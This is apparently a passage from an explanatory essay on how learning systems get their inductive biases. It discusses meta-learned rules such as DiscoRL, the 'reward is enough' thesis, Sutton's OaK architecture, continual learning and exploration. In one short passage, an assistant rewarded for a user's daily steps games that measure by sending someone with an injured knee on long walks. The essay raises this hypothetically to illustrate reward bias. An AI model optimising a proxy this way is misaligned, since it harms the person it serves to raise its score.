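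Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

### The puzzle of sample efficiency

Language models train on trillions of words, while a child learns language from something like a hundred million. Yet Branwen points out that in narrow comparisons, artificial networks seem to learn from little data about as well as people or animals do. The networks can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt and memorize a page of text after seeing it once.

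Branwen considers several explanations for the child's advantage and finds them unconvincing. Children see and hear a great deal, but most of it is repetitive, and people born deaf or blind often reason normally. Children can choose what to learn, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Training on robot data, which should help if having a body were essential, had not improved models' performance on other tasks.

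The brain does not seem to compensate with more computation either. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, an essay by Byrnes, discusses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs around 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. This is only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, though estimates of the brain's speed are very uncertain. Byrnes argues that if the brain's abilities came from an understandable learning algorithm unlike deep learning, training a very powerful system might cost less than $10 million once researchers had found that algorithm. He does not fully believe the argument's assumptions.

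### Branwen's proposal about bias and variance

Branwen suggests that language models minimize variance while brains minimize bias. A language model absorbs facts and superficial patterns that make it reliable on familiar material, but the same patterns cause systematic errors on unusual problems. A brain remembers little and learns erratically, but comes closer to the underlying rule.

Suppose a network learns to add numbers of up to three digits with a shortcut that drops any carry into a fourth digit. It will get 999 + 1 wrong every time, and averaging its answers with those of a hundred copies that learned the same shortcut won't help. A child who understands carrying still makes careless mistakes, but they differ from one attempt to the next, so checking the sum a few times removes most of them.

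The proposed cause is the brain's size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, hundreds of times GPT-3's parameter count, and learns from far less text. Branwen thinks that if such an oversized network were trained on varied data, large training steps would knock it out of one memorized solution after another until it reached a simpler, more general one. Branwen calls this catapulting. It resembles grokking, in which a small network first memorizes a set of arithmetic problems and only much later begins to solve new ones.

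A full test would train a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps 100 trillion, on only about 100 million carefully chosen words, while repeatedly raising and lowering the step size. Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and compare how quickly models trained by different methods improve on them with scale. If the idea is right, a network trained with these step-size changes could do worse on ordinary problems but improve faster with scale on the hard ones. A small image network trained this way might also resist adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool ordinary networks.

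Branwen rates the idea "unlikely" and knows of essentially no research on language models of that size. Branwen cites several recent results in its favor, including one from Kim and colleagues. They trained networks on a fixed supply of text and found that larger networks with stronger regularization (measures against memorizing) learned more from it. But they measured average loss, and the proposal's distinctive prediction is about hard problems, so the proposal remains untested.

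Zador and Branwen use "bias" to mean different things, so both could be right about the brain even though they appear to hold opposite views. When Zador writes that the genomic bottleneck moves brains "from variance to bias", he means inductive bias, the restrictions that evolution places on what an animal learns. Branwen means systematic error. A learner with a strong and correct inductive bias can have very little systematic error, as with the physicist who knows the formula for a falling ball.

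### Searching for a learning rule

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, imitates the relationship between evolution and the brain with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns a task using some rule. In the outer loop, a program measures how well the agent did and adjusts the rule. If η stands for the rule's own parameters and θ for the agent's, one round is

inner: θ′ = θ − α∇L_η(θ)

outer: η ← η + β∇_η J(θ′)

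L_η is the loss the rule gives the agent, J is the return the agent earns after learning, and α and β are step sizes. The outer gradient passes through the agent's update, so it measures how a change in the rule would have changed that return.

In the simplest case, the rule is fixed except for one number, the agent's step size, which plays the role of η. Suppose the return is −(θ − 3)² and the agent starts at θ = 0, where the gradient of the return is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the agent moves to 0.6 and its return rises from −9 to −5.76. The derivative of this new return with respect to the step size is 4.8 × 6 = 28.8. This is positive, so the outer loop increases the step size until it reaches 0.5, which takes the agent to the best value, 3, in one step.

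That rule is perfect for this task but bad for others. If the return were −3(θ − 3)², the gradient would be 18, and the agent would jump to 9, twice as far from the best value as it was at the start. The outer loop has built an assumption about its training tasks into the rule.

The idea of machine-discovered learning rules is decades old. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, dates his first concrete algorithms to his 1987 thesis, when computation cost about 100 million times as much. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a rule using only toy environments, and agents trained with it played Atari games reasonably well. Their search optimized only for reward, yet it arrived by itself at a form of bootstrapping, a technique that people use despite the bias in its estimates.

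### DeepMind's DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*DiscoRL*; Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a much larger search by DeepMind, in which a neural network called the meta-network replaced a hand-written loss. The meta-network receives the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. Some of these predictions have no predefined meaning, so the search can discover what is worth predicting.

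The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it doesn't help agents learn. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. Afterwards the learned rule stays fixed and is used to train new agents from scratch.

The search covered only the meta-network's weights. People still chose the environments, the source of reward, the agents' architecture, the information the meta-network received, and the use of gradient descent to apply the rule's outputs.

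DeepMind produced two main versions of the rule. It optimized Disco57 on 57 Atari games, and Disco103 on those games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or matched leading algorithms on several benchmarks. Disco57's Atari result is less surprising than its other results because it had been optimized on those games, although each test agent learned them from scratch. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, which had not been used to optimize it, and both versions did well on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

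The rules improved as DeepMind increased the number and variety of environments and the amount of experience. They also worked for larger agents than those used in the search. The predictions discovered in the search contained information about coming events, such as large rewards and how uncertain the policy would soon be. In this case, more computation and data improved the learning rule itself as well as the agents that used it.

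Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, and that the best version of Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of experience.

### Tests by other researchers

Gaspard asked whether the training games need human designers. He generated games in which small random networks determine what each action does and how much reward it earns, then kept 16 in which an existing algorithm could learn something useful. He trained a new rule on these games for 225 million steps, under 1% of Disco57's experience. It beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. The table gives average scores on those six after four million steps of learning. DQN is DeepMind's 2015 Q-learning algorithm.

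| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The rule discovered on random games partly transferred to ordinary ones, which is impressive given how little the two resemble each other. Still, DQN outperformed it on all six ordinary games. The experiment had only one discovery run, so it does not show whether a longer search would close the gap.

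Disco103's results are more surprising, since it lost to the ten-year-old DQN on four games. DeepMind had developed Disco103 with agents that used convolutional networks, saw images, and learned for up to 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents were small networks, and in the Atari games they read the 128 bytes of the game's memory. The step size he used may have suited them badly. Even so, these results suggest that a discovered rule can be tuned to the agents it was developed with, as the step size of 0.5 was to its task.

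Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 alongside a partner that was also learning, a situation missing from its training. In one short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did worse than before when the researchers paired it with its partner's original version, so its own skill had declined while the partner improved. With eight times more training, Disco103 overtook a multi-agent version of PPO. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, it scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for PPO, whose agents had developed rigid habits that worked only with each other. The discovered rule can therefore work on problems unlike those it came from, but it is not always better.

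Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the methods of searching for learning rules. DiscoRL's method may therefore be far from the best.

### AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune argued in 2019 that researchers should automate the whole process of designing intelligent systems. People usually invent the parts of such a system one at a time and then work out how they fit together, which Clune calls the manual path. He proposed instead an AI-generating algorithm that would search for the network's architecture and learning rule and generate the environments it learns in. He argues mainly that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, and that evolution has already produced general intelligence this way at least once. DiscoRL automates the search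 for a learning rule, while XLand and Gaspard's random games are early attempts to generate environments.

Byrnes expects people to design the inner algorithm themselves. He made this argument several years before DiscoRL, pointing out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. An outer loop is slow because each trial requires an agent to do a lot of learning, which limits how much of the design it can contribute. He examined a 2021 search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning. By his calculation, the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, about as much as 13 characters of text, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it and made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the options.

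He also doubts that a general-purpose network could efficiently develop something like tree search internally unless people provided the right operations. He considers this consistent with the Bitter Lesson, because all of Sutton's successful examples are learning algorithms that people wrote.

Critics replied that GPT-3 had already learned to learn, since nobody designed the procedure by which it learns tasks from its prompt. Byrnes did not think this was enough for general intelligence, because the model's weights stay the same no matter how much text the prompt contains.

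DiscoRL weakens his historical argument, because its rule is a network that no person wrote and that competes with the best human designs. His argument about how much computation the search takes remains largely intact, since DeepMind needed billions of steps to find one rule, and did so within a framework that people had built. Schmidhuber would set a still higher standard, requiring a true meta-learner to be able to rewrite its own learning algorithm in any computable way, whereas DiscoRL's rule cannot change once the search is over.

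### A simple search and a biased learner

An outer search can follow a very simple rule and still produce a complicated learner. Natural selection can be stated in one sentence, but it produced innate rewards, reflexes and wiring rules. DiscoRL's outer loop is gradient ascent on reward, and it produced a network that researchers have to run experiments on to understand. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link between meta-RL and Bayesian inference, in which training on many tasks gives a network the equivalent of a prior over tasks. That prior is a strong inductive bias that lets the network learn a new task of the same kind from much less data.

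A simple search algorithm may therefore be enough, even if the learner it produces has to be complex. This version of the claim is harder to use because the search itself takes compute. The search also needs its own inductive bias, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed with their counting argument, and its results reflect the tasks it used. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates algorithm-discovery tasks automatically, gives a small example. An automated search on a single task produced instructions for developing RL algorithms that work on unseen games. The instructions emphasize generalization, but much of their advice consists of target scores and warning signs for two games, *Breakout* and *Freeway*.

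## Agents that learn only from their own experience

Some researchers think an agent can learn everything it needs by acting in a rich enough world and receiving a reward, without human text or a long search for its learning rule. The best-known advocates of this view are Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Each has founded a company to build such agents.

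### The argument that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that maximizing a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. Their argument has three steps:

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn as much reward as possible.
2. An agent that learns to maximize reward well enough will therefore acquire those abilities, although nobody trains them separately.
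3. RL agents can become good enough at this in practice.

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To do its job perfectly, the robot would have to recognize dirty utensils, remember where things go, understand conversations that hint at a coming mess, and persuade small children to make less mess. The paper suggests that the choice of reward may matter little, since many other rewards would require the same abilities. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of each game but learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems.

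The first step is almost true by definition. If the best possible behavior involves language, an agent that behaves optimally uses language, just as AIXI is intelligent by definition. But real agents fall short of the maximum, and a narrow agent may earn plenty of reward even in a rich world. Bacteria reproduce very successfully in the same world as people. A robot that wipes every surface once an hour might keep a kitchen 95% as clean as a robot that also reasons with children could, and the remaining 5% would give it only a weak incentive to learn to talk.

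In his reply, *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it comes without specific evidence. This criticism is a little unfair, given AlphaZero, but it is a reasonable objection to the third step. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they do not describe how the agent works, and that a good one might use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They conjecture that trial and error will be effective in rich environments, but do not estimate how much experience it would take.

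"Reward Is Enough" allows an agent to start with some innate knowledge, which some environments demand. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything about lions. Such knowledge cannot come from the agent's own experience, and the paper's hypothesis leaves open where an artificial agent would get it.

### Can one number express every goal?

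Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) object in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that a single-number reward is too narrow. With several co-authors, they develop the case in the journal article *Scalar reward is not enough*, where they prefer agents that receive a separate reward for each objective.

Silver and colleagues point out that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but sometimes no weighting leads to the right choice. Suppose an animal that needs both food and water can choose a place with 10 units of food and no water, one with 10 units of water and no food, or one with 4 units of each. If its reward is a weighted sum, with weight w on food and 1 − w on water, the three places are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so the animal never picks the only place where it could survive.

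A single number does work if the reward is instead the smaller of the two amounts, which makes the places worth 0, 0 and 4. The objection is therefore stronger as a point about learning. An agent that predicts food and water separately can change its behavior as soon as it becomes thirsty, while one that has learned only a combined value has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues also consider a single reward too risky for an agent that must respect human interests, because the agent can sacrifice any one interest for a large enough gain in another.

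David Abel and colleagues proved a more formal limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, and they showed that no such reward can express certain tasks. For example, a robot repeatedly passes two doors, A and B, and its owner wants it to always turn left at one and right at the other, but doesn't mind which is which. A reward that makes both of these patterns optimal must make both directions optimal at each door. Turning left at both doors is then optimal too, which the owner did not want.

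The problem disappears if the robot's situation includes a memory of its last turn. Singh and Precup worked on both papers. The two are compatible because *Reward is enough* defines an environment in a way that lets rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. However, the agent must then remember more and find longer-range connections between its actions and its rewards.

A suitable reward may still be hard to find. OpenAI's Dota program learned about ten times more slowly without its shaped rewards, and in Byrnes's theory, much of the brain's evolved design is in its reward system. Silver and colleagues themselves write that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

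### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a research program in *The Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already know. Future agents would differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They would live in one long stream of experience, and could pursue goals over months or years.
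- They would act through software and machines as well as conversation.
- Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or an exam result, instead of a person's opinion of a proposed answer.
- They would plan and reason in whatever form worked best, including forms unlike human thought.

Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. To do better, they say, it would have had to test its ideas against the world.

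"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its leading example of the transition from human data to experience. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that experience can take a system far beyond its human examples, but AlphaProof did not learn only from its own experience.

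Measured rewards also reintroduce bias. An assistant that earns reward for its user's daily steps could raise the count by sending someone with an injured knee on long walks, and more data would only make it better at this. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's feedback control which measurements count, so that dissatisfaction eventually changes the reward. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), agents would in time design their own reward signals. Something would still have to determine whether those signals were good.

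The Decoder reports that Silver and Sutton thought the technical ingredients, including enough computation and suitable RL algorithms, were already available. Sutton has since become much less satisfied with the algorithms. In July 2026, he and Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. At the time, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed new ideas instead of more tweaks.

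### How the OaK architecture works

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that builds its own concepts. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a 2025 talk by Sutton, lists three main features. Every part of the agent keeps learning, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent continually creates new abstractions in five steps. In terms of the kitchen robot, these are:

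1. It constructs a new feature from its existing ones, for instance one that is active when the gripper is holding a cup.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature active.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, in this case picking up a cup.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model, treating "pick up a cup" as a single action.

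The new options can lead to further features, such as "the table is clear", so the process can repeat at higher levels, all without anyone telling the robot about cups or tables.

The value of choosing an option o in situation s is

value = R(s, o) + γᵏ × V(s′)

where R is the discounted reward collected during the option, k is the number of steps it takes, and V(s′) is the value of the situation in which it ends. Suppose every step costs 1 and the discount γ is 0.999. A 50-step option that ends in a situation worth −100 has a value of −48.8 − 95.1 = −143.9. A 40-step option that ends in one worth −120 has a value of −39.2 − 115.3 = −154.5, so the robot should choose the longer one.

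Treating many steps as one also leaves fewer steps over which errors can build up. This was the most useful change in Park and colleagues' experiments on long tasks. They chose the number of steps by hand, whereas an OaK agent would discover suitable units itself. But planning with a learned model has its own estimator bias, because the planner will favor any option whose result the model overrates.

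OaK is still largely a design. Sutton says some of its parts would be nearly finished if continual deep learning worked, while others have many ideas behind them but no specific proposal. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he says that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero did this, though its model predicted one move at a time. Javed qualifies Sutton's claim by adding that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered itself.

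### Learning which signals to ignore

Sutton proposed a way to learn separate step sizes in 1992, in a paper called *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*. The algorithm, IDBD, predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. After each example, it changes the step size αᵢ of weight i as follows:

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(μ × δxᵢ × hᵢ)

Here δ is the prediction error and xᵢ is the input, so δxᵢ is the direction in which the example pushes the weight. The trace hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and μ is a small constant. If μ = 0.1, hᵢ = 0.5 and δxᵢ = 1, the step size grows by about 5%, and if δxᵢ = −1, it shrinks by about 5%. An input that helps to predict something tends to push its weight the same way several times in a row, which increases its step size. An irrelevant input pushes its weight in random directions, and later examples tend to undo the change, so its step size shrinks.

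The benefit can be large. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 independent inputs of equal strength, but only 10 matter. With a common step size α, noise raises the squared error above its minimum by a fraction of about αn/(2 − αn), where n is the number of weights being updated. For α = 0.0002, this is 11% if all 1,000 weights are updated and 0.1% if only the useful 10 are. Alternatively, the 10 useful weights could use a step size 100 times larger and learn 100 times faster, with the same 11% excess error as updating all 1,000 at the original step size.

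Averaging would also remove this noise but would need more examples. IDBD instead learns an inductive bias, as the title of the 1992 paper says, by discovering which inputs matter. Oak Lab's first research post extends the method to neural networks under the name NetworkIDBD. The Next Web reports that in the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern while ordinary gradient descent fit the noise. These tests support one component of OaK, and a full agent would need that component to work with all the others.

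### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that learns throughout its life faces two separate problems. Catastrophic forgetting means learning something new destroys old knowledge. Loss of plasticity means the network gradually becomes unable to learn.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Learning earlier tasks made the network worse at learning new ones. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a model with no hidden layers. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, deteriorated similarly when it controlled a simulated walking robot on a floor whose friction kept changing.

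In the damaged networks, many units had stopped responding to any input, others had become redundant, and the weights had grown large. A network starts with random weights, which give it a variety of units to build on, and training uses this variety up. Continual backpropagation restores it in four steps:

1. It trains the network in the usual way.
2. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
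3. At regular intervals, it replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights.
4. It sets the new units' outgoing weights to zero, so they do not disturb the network, and protects them from replacement until they have had time to become useful.

At a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per update, a layer of 1,000 units gets one new unit every ten updates. With this small change, the network kept its ability to learn through thousands of tasks. Penalizing large weights also helped a lot, so the exact method may matter less than preserving variety.

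These experiments measured learning on new tasks and did not test whether the network remembered the old ones. Sutton nevertheless calls forgetting "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital interview. He proposes combining new units with individual step sizes, so that a new example changes mainly the weights relevant to it. The idea is plausible, but Sutton expects to need a couple more years to make it work well.

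### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed think an agent must keep learning because the world will always be far more complex than the agent. For example, if the world contains other agents of the same size, no two of them can hold complete models of each other. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes this idea in a setting where an agent of any capacity is limited because it is part of its environment. AIXI avoids the problem because it is separate from its environment and has unlimited computation.

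An agent that cannot model everything can still do well by fitting its knowledge to the part of the world it is in now, then changing it when it moves on. This affects the case for averaging. Suppose method A from the first section, with a standard deviation of 10 per sample, estimates a quantity that drifts at random by about 0.1 between samples. The average of the last N samples then has an error of about

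100/N + 0.01 × N/3

The second term appears because the quantity has changed since the older samples were taken. The error is lowest, at about 1.15, with 173 samples. With 10,000 samples it is 33, whereas it would be 0.01 if the quantity never changed. Adding older samples eventually makes the estimate worse, unless the agent also learns how the quantity changes.

Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against simulators and synthetic data. Javed gives the example of a drone that should navigate by echolocation. Experts would first have to work out what training data the drone needs, unless it learned from its own flights. He accepts that agents should practice in simulation, but wants them to learn the simulator themselves so that they can correct it. Some developers of self-driving cars relied heavily on simulation, which counts against the strong form of this argument. Javed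 replies that large teams of engineers had to keep repairing those simulators.

### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says in the Sequoia Capital interview that such an agent is impossible with current technology. Sutton expects chip performance to improve a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every 18 months, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. If performance improved by only 40% a year, the gain would be about 29-fold.

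The energy needed to move data is a particular difficulty. Suppose an agent runs on 20 watts and has a trillion parameters of two bytes each. If it reads all of them ten times a second, it moves 20 trillion bytes per second, which leaves one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per byte. The memory in today's AI processors uses tens of picojoules per byte. The agent would probably need better hardware and would also have to leave most of its parameters unread at each moment.

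A single stream of experience also limits how much extra computation can help. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes about 315 million in a year, however fast its processor is. Extra computation can support more planning or a larger network, but it cannot generate more real-world experience the way it generated more games for AlphaZero. Sutton answers that digital minds are easy to copy, so a new robot could start with everything an older one had learned. The first robot would still have to learn in real time.

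### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company takes a stricter position on human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* adds that the system should eventually rediscover and go beyond language, science, mathematics and technology. Both accounts come from investors in the company, so they are statements of its ambition.

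*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and has since hired several of Silver's former colleagues. One is Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL and will run reinforcement learning at the company. His hiring may mean that Ineffable intends to let computers discover its learning rule, though that is a guess. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company will train on a recent generation of Nvidia chips, but the superlearner is still only planned.

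Rediscovering language is an especially hard goal to interpret. The laws of physics are the same for every learner, but English is a convention among its speakers. A group of agents could invent their own language if communicating helped them, but they would not arrive at English unless they encountered English speakers or text. They would then be learning from human data, even if they got it through their own experience.

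### Why exploration is a separate problem

An agent that starts from nothing must first do something worth rewarding, which random behavior may never do. In the earlier example of 20 correct choices in a row, an unbiased gradient estimate can be zero for a million episodes. Better exploration can make such a task far easier. Suppose each wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, and each correct one leads to a place it can recognize. If the agent always returns to the furthest place it has reached and tries something it has not yet tried there, it makes at most one mistake per place and succeeds within 21 episodes, or 11 on average.

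That agent must be able to tell which places are new. If each place also has ten lights that flicker on and off at random, it can look 1,024 different ways, and an agent that compares whole images would keep mistaking familiar places for new ones. An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly could keep watching the lights indefinitely. A curious agent therefore needs an inductive bias about which differences matter.

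Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that even good exploration of this kind is not enough, because it searches within one simulator, which offers only what its designers put in. An assistant that learned to use the web in a fixed simulation would never meet a kind of page invented later. Supervised learning on a fixed set of text has the same limitation. They argue that a system keeps becoming more general only if it keeps looking for new data and tasks outside any fixed collection.

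Letting the assistant learn from its actual use would not solve this either. Jiang and colleagues imagine one that finds good deals on Amazon, visits Amazon more often, becomes better at using it and ends up never looking anywhere else. They call this the bootstrap problem, which is different from the bootstrapping of value estimates. Formally, the system gets stuck at parameters θ* that satisfy

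θ* = the θ that minimizes expected loss on data from D(θ*)

where D(θ*) is the data that a system with parameters θ* collects. The system is then the best possible fit to its own experience, so further training on the same kind of experience changes nothing.

Suppose a shopping assistant can choose between shop A, which always saves the user $5, and shop B, which saves $8 on average with a standard deviation of $5. The assistant tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the better average. If savings at B follow a normal distribution, there is a 27% chance that the first visit saves less than $5, in which case the assistant never returns. A million more purchases at A do not correct its estimate of B, because averaging reduces error only in quantities the agent continues to sample.

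Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that the agent cannot yet do perfectly, that it can learn from efficiently, and whose solutions do not contradict those of other tasks. XLand's curriculum follows a similar principle within one simulated world, but Jiang and colleagues leave open how a system should find or invent such tasks in the real world. Their criticism that language models do not explore has become less accurate since 2022, because developers now train those models with RL on the models' own attempts, though mostly on problems that people chose.

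### The dispute over imitation

Pretraining is currently the most successful way around the exploration problem. Sutton's September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off a wide debate about whether it is the right one. Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show it to be wrong, and what it has learned is therefore not a proper starting point for learning from experience. He added that animals do not learn from examples of correct behavior, and that anyone who understood a squirrel's mind would be most of the way to understanding a human one.

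Patel replied in an essay the following month that imitation and RL are much closer than this suggests, because next-token prediction can be seen as RL with one-token episodes and a reward that depends on how well the model predicted. The mathematics largely supports him. If a model assigns probability p to the correct token and earns a reward of 1 for producing it, the expected policy gradient is p∇log p. Imitation uses ∇log p, which points in the same direction but is 1/p times as large. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the imitation gradient is therefore a thousand times larger than the expected RL gradient.

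The comparison fails over longer periods. When a model predicts text that someone has already written, its prediction does not change what comes next, so imitation alone does not teach it the consequences of its actions. Patel answers that RL can teach this later, and that pretraining makes that learning possible. He points to models that solve difficult mathematics problems after such training, and the proofs of late 2026 have made this argument much stronger. Sutton argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that mathematics and Go are special because a program already has rules that determine exactly what each step does. An agent in an office or a forest has to learn what its actions do.

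Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, questioned the comparison with animals in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). Like Zador, he argues that evolution has largely prepared an animal's brain by birth. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that is impractical to repeat. He accepts that pretraining produces a different kind of mind, more like a ghost made of human documents, which lacks an animal's ability to keep learning.

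No known animal is an example of general intelligence that began without a large inheritance, which seriously weakens the use of animals as proof that experience is enough. This does not show that starting from nothing is impossible, since AlphaZero did so in board games.

Oak Lab and Ineffable both promote learning from experience, but only Ineffable proposes to do without human data altogether. Javed says that Oak Lab does not oppose pretraining, and that it objects instead to models whose weights stop changing afterwards. Sutton calls language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

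Several companies are trying to add continual learning to something closer to current models. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* says Engram wants to write a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as a longtime employee does. Fortune (2026) reports that Adaption Labs and Core Automation are looking for new architectures that can learn continuously. The coding company Cursor already updates one of its models from its users' behavior, but in large batches, because training on one example at a time damages what the model knows. Javed doubts that Oak Lab's algorithms could repair an existing model. The algorithms have to learn each weight's step size along with its value, so he would use them to train a language model from the beginning.
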